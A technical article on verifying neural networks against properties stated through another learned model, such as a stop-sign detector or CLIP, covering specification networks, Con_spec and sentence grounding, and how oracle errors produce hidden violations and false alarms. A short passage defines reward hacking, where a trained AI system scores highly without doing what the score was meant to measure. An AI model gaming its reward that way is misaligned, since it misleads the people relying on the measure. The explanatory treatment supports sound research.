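# Exploiting the adversarial weaknesses of a learned specification oracle

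## Checking a neural network against a property written with another network

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network behaves correctly on every input in some set. This requires a precise definition of correct behaviour, which is hard to write for networks that process images. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) illustrates this limit of existing tools with a network that receives pictures from a car's front camera and answers each with "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". The car has to slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. A verifier needs this requirement as constraints on pixel values, but nobody knows how to express in pixel values what all stop signs have in common, whatever their position, shape and orientation. If anyone did, machine learning would be unnecessary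 here, because a programmer could turn the description directly into a stop-sign detector.

They train a second network to recognise stop signs and use its output in the requirement in place of the words "stop sign". This second network is a learned specification oracle, or oracle for short, meaning a trained network whose output decides whether a concept in the property is present in the input. The requirement now relates the outputs of two networks, which a verifier can handle. But the oracle also makes mistakes, so a driving network can provably satisfy the written requirement and still drive past a real stop sign.

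### What a verifier proves

The network whose behaviour is in question is the network under test, f. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of the problem, which is to decide whether

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Here P defines the input region, the set of inputs over which the property should hold, and Q is the condition the output must meet. A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The verifier either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists. Ordinary testing cannot show that none exists. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, observe that testing gives a lower bound on the number of failures, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper bound.

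A finite computation can cover infinitely many inputs, as a toy case shows. Let the whole network be one unit that computes f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), let the region be all x from 0 to 1, and let the property be f(x) ≤ 1. As x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so taking the maximum with 0 gives values between 0 and 1. This proves that the property holds everywhere in the region without evaluating f at any sample point. The same bounds don't settle whether the stricter property f(x) ≤ 0.5 holds, but x = 0.9 is a counterexample because f(0.9) = 0.8.

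Many verifiers push ranges of this kind, or tighter geometric shapes, through all the layers of a network. The ranges tend to grow too loose, in which case the tool can split the region into pieces and try each one separately. Xie and colleagues instead write every unit of the network as a logical constraint, add the negation of the property, and give the system to a constraint solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

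Verifiers do not always finish. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual competition scores them. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rarely know the right answer beforehand. When two tools give conflicting answers, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation and run it through the network to check whether it breaks the property.

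These methods can easily handle requirements on inputs that are already meaningful measurements. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, networks advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision using five numbers, including the distance, angle and speed of the intruding aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues report one requirement that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The engineers could simply write down "directly ahead" as an interval of angles. No such interval defines a stop sign, or a dog, the example Bollig (2026) uses in *Verification of Neural Networks* to make the same point about image classifiers.

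### Local robustness and what it leaves out

What researchers can write down for images is stability. A network is locally robust around a picture x if no small change to x alters its answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, state the condition as

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x),

where x′ is any altered picture, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two, and ε is the largest distance that counts as small. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The condition suits a verifier very well, since it needs no account of what the picture shows, and this is largely why the field settled on it. Alberti and colleagues judge that verification research remains centred on robustness, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes local robustness as the specification in most existing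 work.

Robustness is still a weak requirement. The formula compares the network only with itself, so a driving network that outputs "accelerate" for every picture is robust. Even where f classifies x correctly, the guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of x, and somebody has to choose x. A traffic-sign benchmark in the 2026 competition illustrates how narrow this can be. It uses three networks, with three test images picked at random for each, and tests robustness at five values of ε, which makes 45 queries. If a verifier proved all of them, it would show that nine pairings of a network with an image are stable under small changes to the pixels, but it would not address whether a car brakes.

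Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that verified neighbourhoods around every training image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 0% of the test images. In one of their examples, a handwritten 1 from the test set is about 0.53 away from the nearest training image, but the network misreads a picture only 0.2 away from that training image as an 8. Any neighbourhood that a verifier can certify around the training image must therefore be smaller than 0.2, too small to include the test digit. Goodfellow and Papernot had earlier raised the general difficulty that nobody can list in advance all the natural pictures around which a classifier ought to be stable.

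### Replacing the concept with a verdict

The second network gets around this because it gives an answer for every picture, familiar or not. Write g for the oracle, with the answers "yes" and "no", and R for the input region. There are then two properties to keep apart. The intended property is the requirement as people mean it:

for all x in R: if x shows a stop sign, then f(x) = "decelerate".

The oracle property is the same requirement with the concept replaced by the oracle's verdict:

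for all x in R: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier checks the oracle property and has no access to the intended one. The two properties coincide if g is right about every picture in R. Where g is wrong, they can differ in two ways. An input that violates the intended property but not the oracle property is a hidden violation. For example, g outputs "no" for a picture with a stop sign, and the car accelerates without contradicting the proof. An input that violates only the oracle property is a false alarm, as when g outputs "yes" for a picture without a stop sign and the verifier reports the car's failure to brake as a fault.

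Xie and colleagues point out that the logic is the same however many networks a property involves and whichever of them serve as the specification. The units of g become constraints alongside the units of f. Existing solvers therefore need little modification, although the standard query language for verifiers, VNN-LIB, assumed a single network until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). However, the solver also treats g's errors as part of the definition of a stop sign. Running a reported counterexample through the networks, as the competition's organisers do, would not expose such an error, because g would give the same wrong answer again. To reduce the risk, Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors.

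Something close to a learned oracle already appears among the competition's standard benchmarks. In one, a generator network takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A discriminator network then estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays near the input distance, so nobody had to define "a vehicle at this distance" in pixels. A proof establishes only that the two networks agree about the distance to within a margin, not that a person looking at the image would see a vehicle that far away. The benchmark's description also suggests that the discriminator was trained with the generator, in which case the benchmark does not follow the advice about independence.

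### CLIP as a ready-made oracle

Training a separate detector for every concept takes labelled pictures and work. With CLIP, one can describe the concept in a phrase instead. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Both kinds of embedding lie in the same space, so one can measure how near a picture is to a sentence.

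CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). For each training batch of N pairs, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, CLIP forms an N-by-N table of the similarities between every image and every caption. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and training adjusts both encoders to raise those entries relative to the others, so that each image fits its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and each caption its own image. This procedure trains CLIP to match captions with pictures, not to detect whether a given object is present, and people who write captions leave out much of what a picture contains.

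The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, both have length 5 and their product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. When one of the vectors is the embedding of an image and the other the embedding of a phrase that names a concept, the cosine is the concept score of that image. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, who use CLIP to state properties of another image classifier, average the embeddings of several captions for each concept, since different wordings give slightly different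 vectors.

To classify a picture, CLIP needs only a list of captions, such as "a photo of a stop sign". It computes the cosine between the picture and each caption and selects the caption with the highest value. Mangal and colleagues note that the same procedure can decide whether a concept is associated with an image, if the captions describe concepts instead of classes. Here is how that might go for three pictures and three captions, with invented scores:

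| Picture | "a photo of a stop sign" | "a photo of a speed limit sign" | "a photo of an empty road" | Selected caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in plain view | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 | stop sign |
| Stop sign half behind a branch | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 | empty road |
| Red advertisement on a pole | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | stop sign |

The oracle is right about the first picture, so the oracle property requires the car to brake. The second picture also contains a stop sign, but the verdict is "empty road", so the property doesn't require braking, and a network that accelerates here commits a hidden violation. The third would produce a false alarm if the car correctly drove on. The second verdict also depends on the list of captions. Without the caption about the empty road, "stop sign" would win by 0.23 to 0.22, with no change to the picture or to CLIP. Whoever writes the captions is therefore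 writing part of the specification, and may not realise it.

On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, CLIP picks the correct class 76.2% of the time without having trained on the benchmark's labels. This matches the accuracy of a standard network that did train on them, though CLIP still misclassifies nearly a quarter of the photographs. Its error rate on stop signs may differ, but a verifier that relies on CLIP cannot tell which images CLIP has misjudged, so it cannot exclude them.

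### Four terms for the ways a learned judge can fail

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a network misjudge it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In the formula for local robustness, it is any x′ within distance ε of x that receives a different answer. Such inputs can exist for an oracle as well as for the network under test.

A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies a concept in the training data and that a network uses instead of the concept. If nearly all the stop signs in a set of pictures stand at crossroads, a network can do well on that set by responding to crossroads. It may then miss a stop sign at the exit of a car park, even if nobody has tampered with the picture.

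Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to track its goal less well once somebody optimises for it. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until a school starts teaching to the exam. Similarly, an oracle that is accurate on ordinary pictures could become less reliable once developers train or select networks to pass its checks.

Reward hacking is a version of this problem in which an AI system trained by reward gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. The score often comes from a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgements, and another model is then trained to raise those predictions. Reward models and oracles both replace a person's judgement with a trained network, but a reward model's score is used in training, while an oracle's verdict is used in a proof.

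In the stop-sign case, the car may fail to brake even if the verifier has no bugs and the driving network satisfies the oracle property on every picture in the region, because the oracle is itself a trained network and can be wrong.

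## Three ways to state a property through a learned model

A verification can use an oracle at different points. Xie and colleagues put it inside the formula the verifier checks. Mangal and colleagues compute concept scores from the internal vectors of the network under test, so the verifier never handles CLIP's image encoder. In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) run a learned detector once per picture, before the verifier starts. The choice determines how many of the oracle's verdicts a proof depends on and whether anyone can inspect them.

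A verifier needs no oracle when a known formula connects the meaningful quantity with the network's input. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) verifies a small controller that has to keep a car on a road in a crosswind. The sensor readings lie between −4 and 4 metres, and the network receives each reading x as (x + 4)/8, a number between 0 and 1. The paper uses the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of linking a proof about these scaled numbers to a claim about the road. Its tool bridges the gap by translating a specification in metres into one about the network's inputs. The translation is exact because someone wrote the formula, but no such formula exists for stop signs.

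### Specification networks

Xie and colleagues call their oracles specification networks. They write a property in three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of network runs, and a condition on the outputs. The stop-sign property becomes

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

The first part ensures that both networks receive the same picture, and the last is the oracle property.

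To hand this to a constraint solver, they give every unit v of both networks a variable X_v for its output. Many units output max(0, s), where s is the weighted sum of what they receive, and for these the constraints are

s ≤ 0 → X_v = 0  and  s > 0 → X_v = s.

The constraints for all the units of f together form a formula φ_f, which holds exactly when the variables have the values that f would compute. A formula φ_g does the same for g. With φ_pre and φ_post for the conditions on inputs and outputs, the whole property is

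ψ = (φ_pre ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → φ_post.

The solver searches for values that make the negation ¬ψ true, here a picture for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". The network satisfies the property if and only if ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. The printed Theorem 1 has "satisfiable" instead, but that must be a slip, since its next sentence treats a solution of ¬ψ as a violation.

A toy example shows how the proof depends on the oracle. Suppose a picture is a single number x from 0 to 1. The oracle g computes max(0, x − 0.5) and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. The controller f computes max(0, x − 0.6) and brakes when the result is positive. The solver looks for a counterexample, which is any x above 0.5 but no higher than 0.6, such as 0.55. If the developers lower f's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, no counterexample exists and the property holds. But the 0.5 threshold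 came from g. If real stop signs begin at x = 0.3, the proof still succeeds, and the car ignores every sign between 0.3 and 0.4.

Another learned model can decide which pictures count at all. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and nobody minds much how a network classifies noise. Xie and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder h, a network that learns to reproduce its own input and tends to do so badly when the input is unlike its training data. They then require the original property P only where the reproduction is close:

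if ‖x − h(x)‖ ≤ ε, then P(x, f(x)).

They compared counterexamples with and without this guard on MNIST. Without it, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to the original digits. They show two counterexamples found with the guard and judge them much more meaningful, though they do not measure the difference. The guard is also an oracle for the concept "natural picture". If h reproduces an unusual but real picture badly, the property does not cover that picture.

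Their experiment used the MNIST digits and the first ten classes of a German traffic-sign dataset, with three properties:

- P1: if g recognises class c, then f outputs c.
- P2: if the autoencoder accepts the picture and f outputs c, then f's confidence exceeds a threshold δ.
- P3: the outputs of two networks with different architectures differ by at most ε.

P2 is meant to require that f classifies natural pictures correctly and with high confidence. But the only class in the formula is the one f chose, so a confident wrong answer satisfies it.

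The networks were tiny. For P1 on traffic signs, f had three hidden layers of 12 units, g had three of five units, and the pictures were 16×16 pixels. Each dataset had 10 tasks for P1, 200 for P2 (ten values of ε and twenty of δ) and 10 for P3. Five repetitions with newly trained networks brought the total to 2,200 tasks, each with a 30-minute limit on a modest computer.

| Property | MNIST digits | Traffic signs |
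|---|---|---|
| P1 | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for every network |
| P2 | Counterexamples throughout | Counterexamples throughout |
| P3 | Counterexamples throughout | Counterexamples throughout |

Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to training, since they had done nothing to make the networks satisfy the properties. They suspect that P1 held for traffic signs because of the low resolution.

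By this count, 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof, but it is hard to know how meaningful those proofs are. P1 puts no limit on the input, so it covers every possible list of 256 numbers, including noise. It would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed on all of them, and a g that never outputs "yes" would produce the same 50 proofs. Xie and colleagues do not report g's accuracy or how often it outputs "yes". They also do not separate the P1 counterexamples on MNIST into faults of f and mistakes of g. The experiment does show, as they intended, that an existing solver can process such properties.

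Exact constraints for every unit become harder to compute as networks grow. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) replaces them with looser relaxations that are easier to compute, to verify larger systems that combine networks with symbolic reasoning. The standard query format was another obstacle. Before VNN-LIB 2.0, users had to merge several networks into one file for verification, even though they deployed them as separate files, as Roy and colleagues point out. The new version also allows a property to refer to a hidden layer, where Mangal and colleagues state theirs.

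### Con_spec: comparing concepts inside the network

Mangal and colleagues use CLIP as the oracle. Its image encoder is far larger than a specification network with a few dozen units, and they judged that adding it to the constraints would create a major scalability problem. Their specification language, Con_spec, avoids this by comparing concepts instead of testing whether one is present, and by computing the comparison from vectors that the network under test already produces.

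The basic expression is the strength predicate, con₁ > con₂. It is true of a picture x if

r(con₁, x) > r(con₂, x),

where the concept map r assigns a number to each pairing of a concept with a picture. With CLIP as the oracle, that number is the concept score. Users combine strength predicates by "and", "or" and "not" with statements about the network's output. One example is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

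which requires that whenever the network outputs "truck", wheels score higher than ears. Mangal and colleagues describe such a property as a formal explanation, a check that the network says "truck" for the right reasons. The implication runs the opposite way from the stop-sign property, because the network's output is now the condition and the oracle's verdict the conclusion. A proof would therefore not establish that the network recognises trucks. The comparison is also relative, so a picture with neither wheels nor ears still gets an order between them.

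The language can also express that a picture "has" a concept, meaning that the concept scores higher than every other concept on a list. If the list includes wheels and a metallic surface, no picture can have both, since each would have to outscore the other. Mangal and colleagues usually leave only irrelevant concepts on the list, so somebody has to decide beforehand which ones are irrelevant.

Their network under test is ResNet18, an image classifier. It splits into an encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding w of 512 numbers, and a head, which turns w into a score for each class. CLIP's embeddings also have 512 numbers, but the two spaces have nothing to do with each other until somebody aligns them. Mangal and colleagues learn an affine map, z = Mw + d, by choosing the matrix M and the vector d that minimise the average of

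‖Mw + d − v‖²

over the training pictures, where v is CLIP's own embedding of the same picture. They then compute concept scores from z instead of v. Both the network's answer and its concept scores now depend on w alone, and the two image encoders drop out of the proof.

The map is approximate, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test pictures. In one example, CLIP correctly labels a photograph "plane" while ResNet18 labels it "ship", and applying CLIP's classification procedure to the mapped vector also gives "ship". Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that they have to validate the concept map statistically anyway.

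A counterexample to the truck property is an embedding w that meets four conditions:

1. every coordinate of w lies within the chosen region, l_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i;
2. the head gives "truck" at least as high a score as any other class;
3. z = Mw + d;
4. cos(z, ears) > cos(z, wheels).

The first three are linear because this head is a single linear layer. The fourth reduces to a linear one because the length of z, which each cosine divides by, appears on both sides and cancels. Suppose the text embedding for wheels is (1, 0), the one for ears is (0, 1), and z = (3, 4). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying both by the length of z, which is 5, gives 3 and 4 and keeps the order. An ordinary solver finishes the resulting linear problem within a few seconds. Mangal and colleagues also use the solver to find the largest margin by which ears can outscore wheels, which measures how badly the property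 fails.

They tried this on RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes that people have labelled for 18 attributes, such as "wheels" and "hairy". They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had that label. Trucks have six relevant and twelve irrelevant attributes, which gives 72 predicates of the form "relevant > irrelevant". All ten classes together give 522.

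Before any proof, they checked the concept map by measuring how often each predicate held on test pictures of the right class. The rates for trucks were consistently high except where the predicate involved "text", which counts as relevant to trucks. Other classes gave similar results, with or without the affine map. This is some evidence that the scores make sense, but the check compares them with an expectation about the class rather than with the contents of each picture. A truck with its wheels out of view still counts as a success if wheels score higher than ears, so the check doesn't show whether the wheels score responds to wheels or to trucks in general.

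Mangal and colleagues then tried to prove only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training pictures, reasoning that these are more likely to be meaningful. This excludes concepts that CLIP handles badly, but it may also exclude real faults, because with the affine map a low rate can come from CLIP, the map or ResNet18 itself.

The input region for a given class is a box in the space of embeddings, where each coordinate ranges from its lowest to its highest value in a group of pictures. The box contains much more than the embeddings of those pictures. Suppose two truck pictures have the mapped embeddings (2, 1) and (5, 4), with wheels as the first coordinate and ears as the second. Both satisfy wheels > ears, but the smallest box around them also contains (2, 4), which violates the property, though perhaps no photograph would produce that vector. With 512 coordinates, the box has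 vastly more corners that combine values from different pictures.

The results for trucks and cars are consistent with this. Boxes around all the images that ResNet18 assigned to a class gave the largest violations, and boxes around only the correctly classified images gave somewhat smaller ones. Mangal and colleagues then divided the images by the pattern of active units in the network, which produced 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. Violations were lower again, and different boxes satisfied different specifications. Only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had zero violation for every specification. Each of these contained a single valid input, so the proof for each amounts to evaluating the network at one point.

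They had less success when they used CLIP itself as the classifier and dropped the affine map. Every specification they tried had a counterexample. The largest violation was around 0.3 for boxes reaching a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the average embedding, and about 6 for boxes reaching two standard deviations. They could not tell whether CLIP was at fault or the boxes were too large. Overall, they conclude that such properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

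They write that a proof can be trusted only as far as the concept map gives each predicate its intended meaning, and that they would not attempt to verify a concept that CLIP represents badly. A later paper by much the same team, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), keeps the affine map and the predicates but uses them for debugging and run-time checks instead of proofs.

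### Grounding a sentence in one image

Elboher and colleagues start from a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The beak's position varies between photographs, so no fixed set of pixels expresses the requirement. They look for the beak in one given photograph x and leave the verifier unchanged.

A language model first parses the sentence into an object, "bird beak", and an operation, "occlude". A detector that accepts free-text descriptions, Grounding DINO, then draws a box around the object. The user sees the box and can reject it, in which case the procedure returns "unknown". If the user approves, a program generates the property

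for all x′ in B(x, box): f(x′) = f(x),

where B(x, box) contains every version of the photograph with the boxed region masked. This is local robustness with a more meaningful set of changes. It also inherits a weakness of local robustness, because the formula requires a stable answer where the sentence asked for a correct one. The bird classifier in their experiment was right about 75% of the time, so for roughly a quarter of photographs a proof would establish a stable mistake.

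In this design, the learned models run before the proof and do not appear in the formula, so the verifier receives only coordinates and an operation. Each photograph has one box, and a person can see whether it is in the right place, whereas a specification network gives a verdict for every input in the region, including infinitely many that nobody will ever look at.

Elboher and colleagues tested the parsing on one dataset of credit applications and one of bird photographs, using Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini. The language models identified the object and the operation correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the setting. The operation must come from a fixed list of nine, such as removing the object, adding noise or raising the brightness. In a worked example in the instructions, cars that "are not clear" become cars with added noise. The phrase has several other possible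 readings, so the parser also determines part of what the sentence means.

Finding the object was much harder. They varied how fully the parser described the object and how confident the detector had to be, and judged the results by hand:

| Description of the object | Confidence thresholds | Correct location |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Loose | 55% |
| Detailed | Tight | 23% |
| Minimal | Loose | 55% |
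| Minimal | Tight | 38% |
| Any of the four settings | – | 83% |

The last row counts a case as a success if at least one setting found the right region. An automatic procedure could reach that figure only if it could tell which setting was right in each case. A user who saw all four results could pick the right one, but success would then depend largely on the approval step.

A wrong box yields a valid proof about the wrong pixels. If the detector marks the bird's feet instead of its beak, the verifier may correctly prove that masking the feet leaves the answer unchanged, and the classifier could still fail when a leaf covers the beak. If the pixels inside the box may take any value, a proof for a box that is too large still covers all changes to the beak, but a box that is too small leaves some out. Elboher and colleagues write that users can apply existing verifiers through their interface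 without losing soundness or completeness. That is true of the generated property, but whether that property matches the sentence depends on the box and on the person who approved it.

The paper shows a counterexample for one photograph of a flower but does not report how many properties the verifier proved or refuted. It also leaves a study with real users for later, so there is no evidence yet on how reliably people notice a bad box. Each proof covers only one photograph, so anyone who wanted assurance about birds in general would have to approve a great many boxes.

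### Later variants and what each design trusts

Two other recent designs divide the work between learned and checked parts differently. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) outlines a system for an experimental NASA rover that has to follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model proposes several precise readings of the English requirement, and the user accepts or rejects example scenarios until one reading remains. Software translates that reading into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and then into a monitor. For each camera image, CLIP scores the image's similarity to the statements that the rover is on the path and that it has reached the cone. A statement counts as true if its score exceeds 0.4. The monitor checks only the images it receives and proves nothing about others. The user approves the reading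 of the requirement but not the threshold, and a different threshold could reverse a verdict.

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) applies the idea to medical reports. A vision language model writes its findings from an image, then a diagnosis. Software translates the findings into logic, and a constraint solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under clinical rules that a language model drafted and clinicians corrected. The guarantee deliberately excludes perception, so if the findings mention a fracture that the image doesn't show, a diagnosis that follows from the fracture still passes the check.

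Neider, one of the inventors of specification networks, has since co-authored a more cautious paper, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that engineers treat large general-purpose models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles" and check their outputs independently wherever correctness can be formally specified. This works well for a language model that drafts a formula, because a person or a solver can examine the draft. It helps less with the stop sign, because there is no independent formula to check g's outputs against.

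For each design, the last column of this table lists what has to be right before the result carries over to the intended property.

| Design | What decides the concept | What the software checks | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification network | A detector g trained for the concept | Every input in the region, with g's units among the constraints | g's verdict on every input in the region, and the autoencoder if there is one |
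| Con_spec | Concept scores from CLIP's text embeddings | Every vector in a box of the tested network's embeddings | CLIP, the affine map, the captions and the choice of relevant concepts |
| Sentence grounding | A language model and an object detector | All permitted changes inside one box in one photograph | The parsed operation and the box, which a person can inspect |
| Rover monitor | A CLIP similarity above 0.4 | The sequence of images received | CLIP's verdict on each image, and the threshold |
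| Medical report check | The model that writes the findings | Whether the diagnosis follows from the findings | The findings, their translation into logic and the clinical rules |

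## How the oracle's errors become false proofs and false alarms

A proof of the stop-sign property covers the pictures that the oracle g accepts. Within the input region R, let S be the pictures that really show a stop sign, G the pictures for which g outputs "yes", and B the pictures on which the driving network f brakes. The oracle property is G ⊆ B, meaning that f brakes on every picture that g accepts. The intended property is S ⊆ B, meaning that f brakes on every picture that really shows a stop sign. There is a gap between them whenever the oracle property holds and the intended property fails.

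A proof that G ⊆ B rules out failures on every sign that g recognises, even if the oracle is imperfect, so the car can ignore only signs that g misses. But a network that brakes exactly when g outputs "yes" satisfies the oracle property and ignores every sign that g misses. The oracle property therefore guarantees the intended one for every possible network only if g misses no sign in R.

Specifications of ordinary software can be wrong in the same way. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well language models write formal specifications for programs. In one task, paired numbers had to have no common factor, but a model's specification only required at least one of them to be odd. That specification accepts the pair (3, 6), so a verifier could certify a program that outputs it. *VerusEval* (2026) calls such a specification unsound and one that rejects correct results incomplete. Unsoundness corresponds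 to hidden violations, and incompleteness to false alarms. A reader who knows what a common factor is can find and correct the mistake in this specification, but a learned oracle's mistakes are spread over its weights, where nobody can read them.

### Bugs, loose bounds and the embedding gap

A faulty verifier, rather than the oracle, may cause a wrong result by reporting that the oracle property holds when it does not. For example, verifiers often treat a network's values as exact real numbers, while deployed networks round them to between 4 and 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues note that this mismatch has affected the soundness of existing tools. More careful arithmetic or a second verifier can expose such a fault. Neither helps against an oracle error, because the verifier's result is then correct for the property it checked.

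Loose approximations cause a different problem. They can stop a tool from proving a true property, but they don't create false proofs. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a tool that bounds the two terms separately finds only that each lies between 0 and 1. It then puts their difference between −1 and 1 and cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) describes this overestimation as a severe limit on interval methods. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) makes the same distinction for a method that checks whether two versions of a program behave alike, where a loose description of a function can raise a false alarm but cannot make the check unsound. Running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes a false alarm caused by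 a loose approximation, but not one caused by the oracle.

The embedding gap is closer to the oracle problem. Daggitt and colleagues split a proof about a whole system into three steps:

1. The system is safe if its controller satisfies a property stated in real units, such as metres.
2. Any network that satisfies a matching property on scaled inputs also satisfies the one in metres.
3. The trained network satisfies the property on scaled inputs.

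The embedding gap concerns the second step, which Daggitt and colleagues' tool carries out with the known scaling formula. With an oracle, this step would have to show that any network that satisfies the oracle property also satisfies the intended one. If g misses even one sign, the network that copies g is a counterexample, so no better translation can help. Daggitt and colleagues write that their method does not easily apply to computer vision, which lacks clearly defined criteria of correctness.

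### Which errors hide a violation

When a concept is the condition of a property, as in the stop-sign property, missing the concept hides a violation and detecting it where it is absent raises a false alarm. When the concepts are in the conclusion, as in Con_spec's truck property, predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, scoring a concept too high can hide a violation. Suppose the network outputs "truck" for a photograph of a dog, and an accurate oracle would score ears at 0.26 and wheels at 0.21. With those scores, the verifier would report a violation. If something in the photograph raises the wheels score to 0.27, the conclusion becomes true and the violation is hidden. An ears score that is too low can have the same effect. The opposite errors on a photograph of a real truck produce a false alarm.

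The word "not" reverses the direction again. "If the car does not brake, there is no stop sign" is logically the same requirement as before, with the concept moved to the conclusion. A missed sign still hides the violation, because it makes the oracle evaluate "there is no stop sign" as true. One example rule from Mangal and colleagues has both plain and negated concepts in its condition. It requires the label "truck" or "car" for any picture that has a metallic surface and wheels and does not have ears. The oracle hides a violation of this rule if it misses the wheels or detects ears that are not there. Each added concept in the condition also gives the oracle another chance to wrongly exclude a picture. If each of the three verdicts is right for 98% of trucks, and the errors are independent, about 94% of trucks meet the condition, and the rule does not constrain the network's output for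 the other 6%.

Developers are also much more likely to notice signs that the oracle invents than signs that it misses. The verifier searches the region for pictures that g accepts and f mishandles. A single invented sign can be enough for a counterexample, and a person who looks at the picture may recognise the oracle's mistake. The search doesn't return a violation hidden by a miss, because the two networks' outputs satisfy the property there. Developers who correct only what the verifier reports will tend to remove the inventions and leave the misses. They may even add misses, since the simplest way to stop false alarms is to make g stricter.

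### Twenty missed signs in 10,000 pictures

Invented numbers show how much can stay hidden. Let the region consist of just 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show stop signs. The oracle misses 2% of the signs and sees signs in 1% of the other pictures:

| | g outputs "yes" | g outputs "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| No stop sign | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

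The oracle is right about 98.9% of the pictures. A network that brakes only for the 1,070 pictures in the first column satisfies the oracle property, although it drives past 20 stop signs. If a network instead brakes for all 1,000 signs and nothing else, it does exactly what people want, but the verifier can find 90 counterexamples.

If the network's failures are unrelated to the oracle's, however, most of them are exposed. Suppose the network ignores 20 signs picked at random. On average, 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 of them fall among the oracle's misses, and the other 19.6 appear as counterexamples. The probability that all 20 stay hidden is less than 1 in 10⁴¹. A network that ignores only one sign picked at random has a 2% chance of passing if it also brakes on the 90 pictures without signs.

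The expected number of hidden failures is the number of failures multiplied by the share that the oracle also misses. This share is 2% when the errors are independent and 100% for the network that copies the oracle, even though the oracle is equally accurate in both cases.

Finding the hidden failures by hand would be slow. About one in every 447 of the 8,930 pictures that g rejected contains a missed sign, so somebody would have to check roughly 1,240 of these pictures, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one.

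The false alarms depend heavily on how common the concept is. Stop signs are probably much rarer in ordinary driving than in this set. If only 100 of the 10,000 pictures showed one, the same error rates would produce 98 correct "yes" verdicts and 99 wrong ones. More than half of the pictures on which the property requires braking would then contain no stop sign.

### Errors that the two networks share

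Xie and colleagues advise training the oracle on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to keep this overlap small. Their own experiment followed this advice only partly, since f and g both had three hidden layers of ten units for P1 on the handwritten digits.

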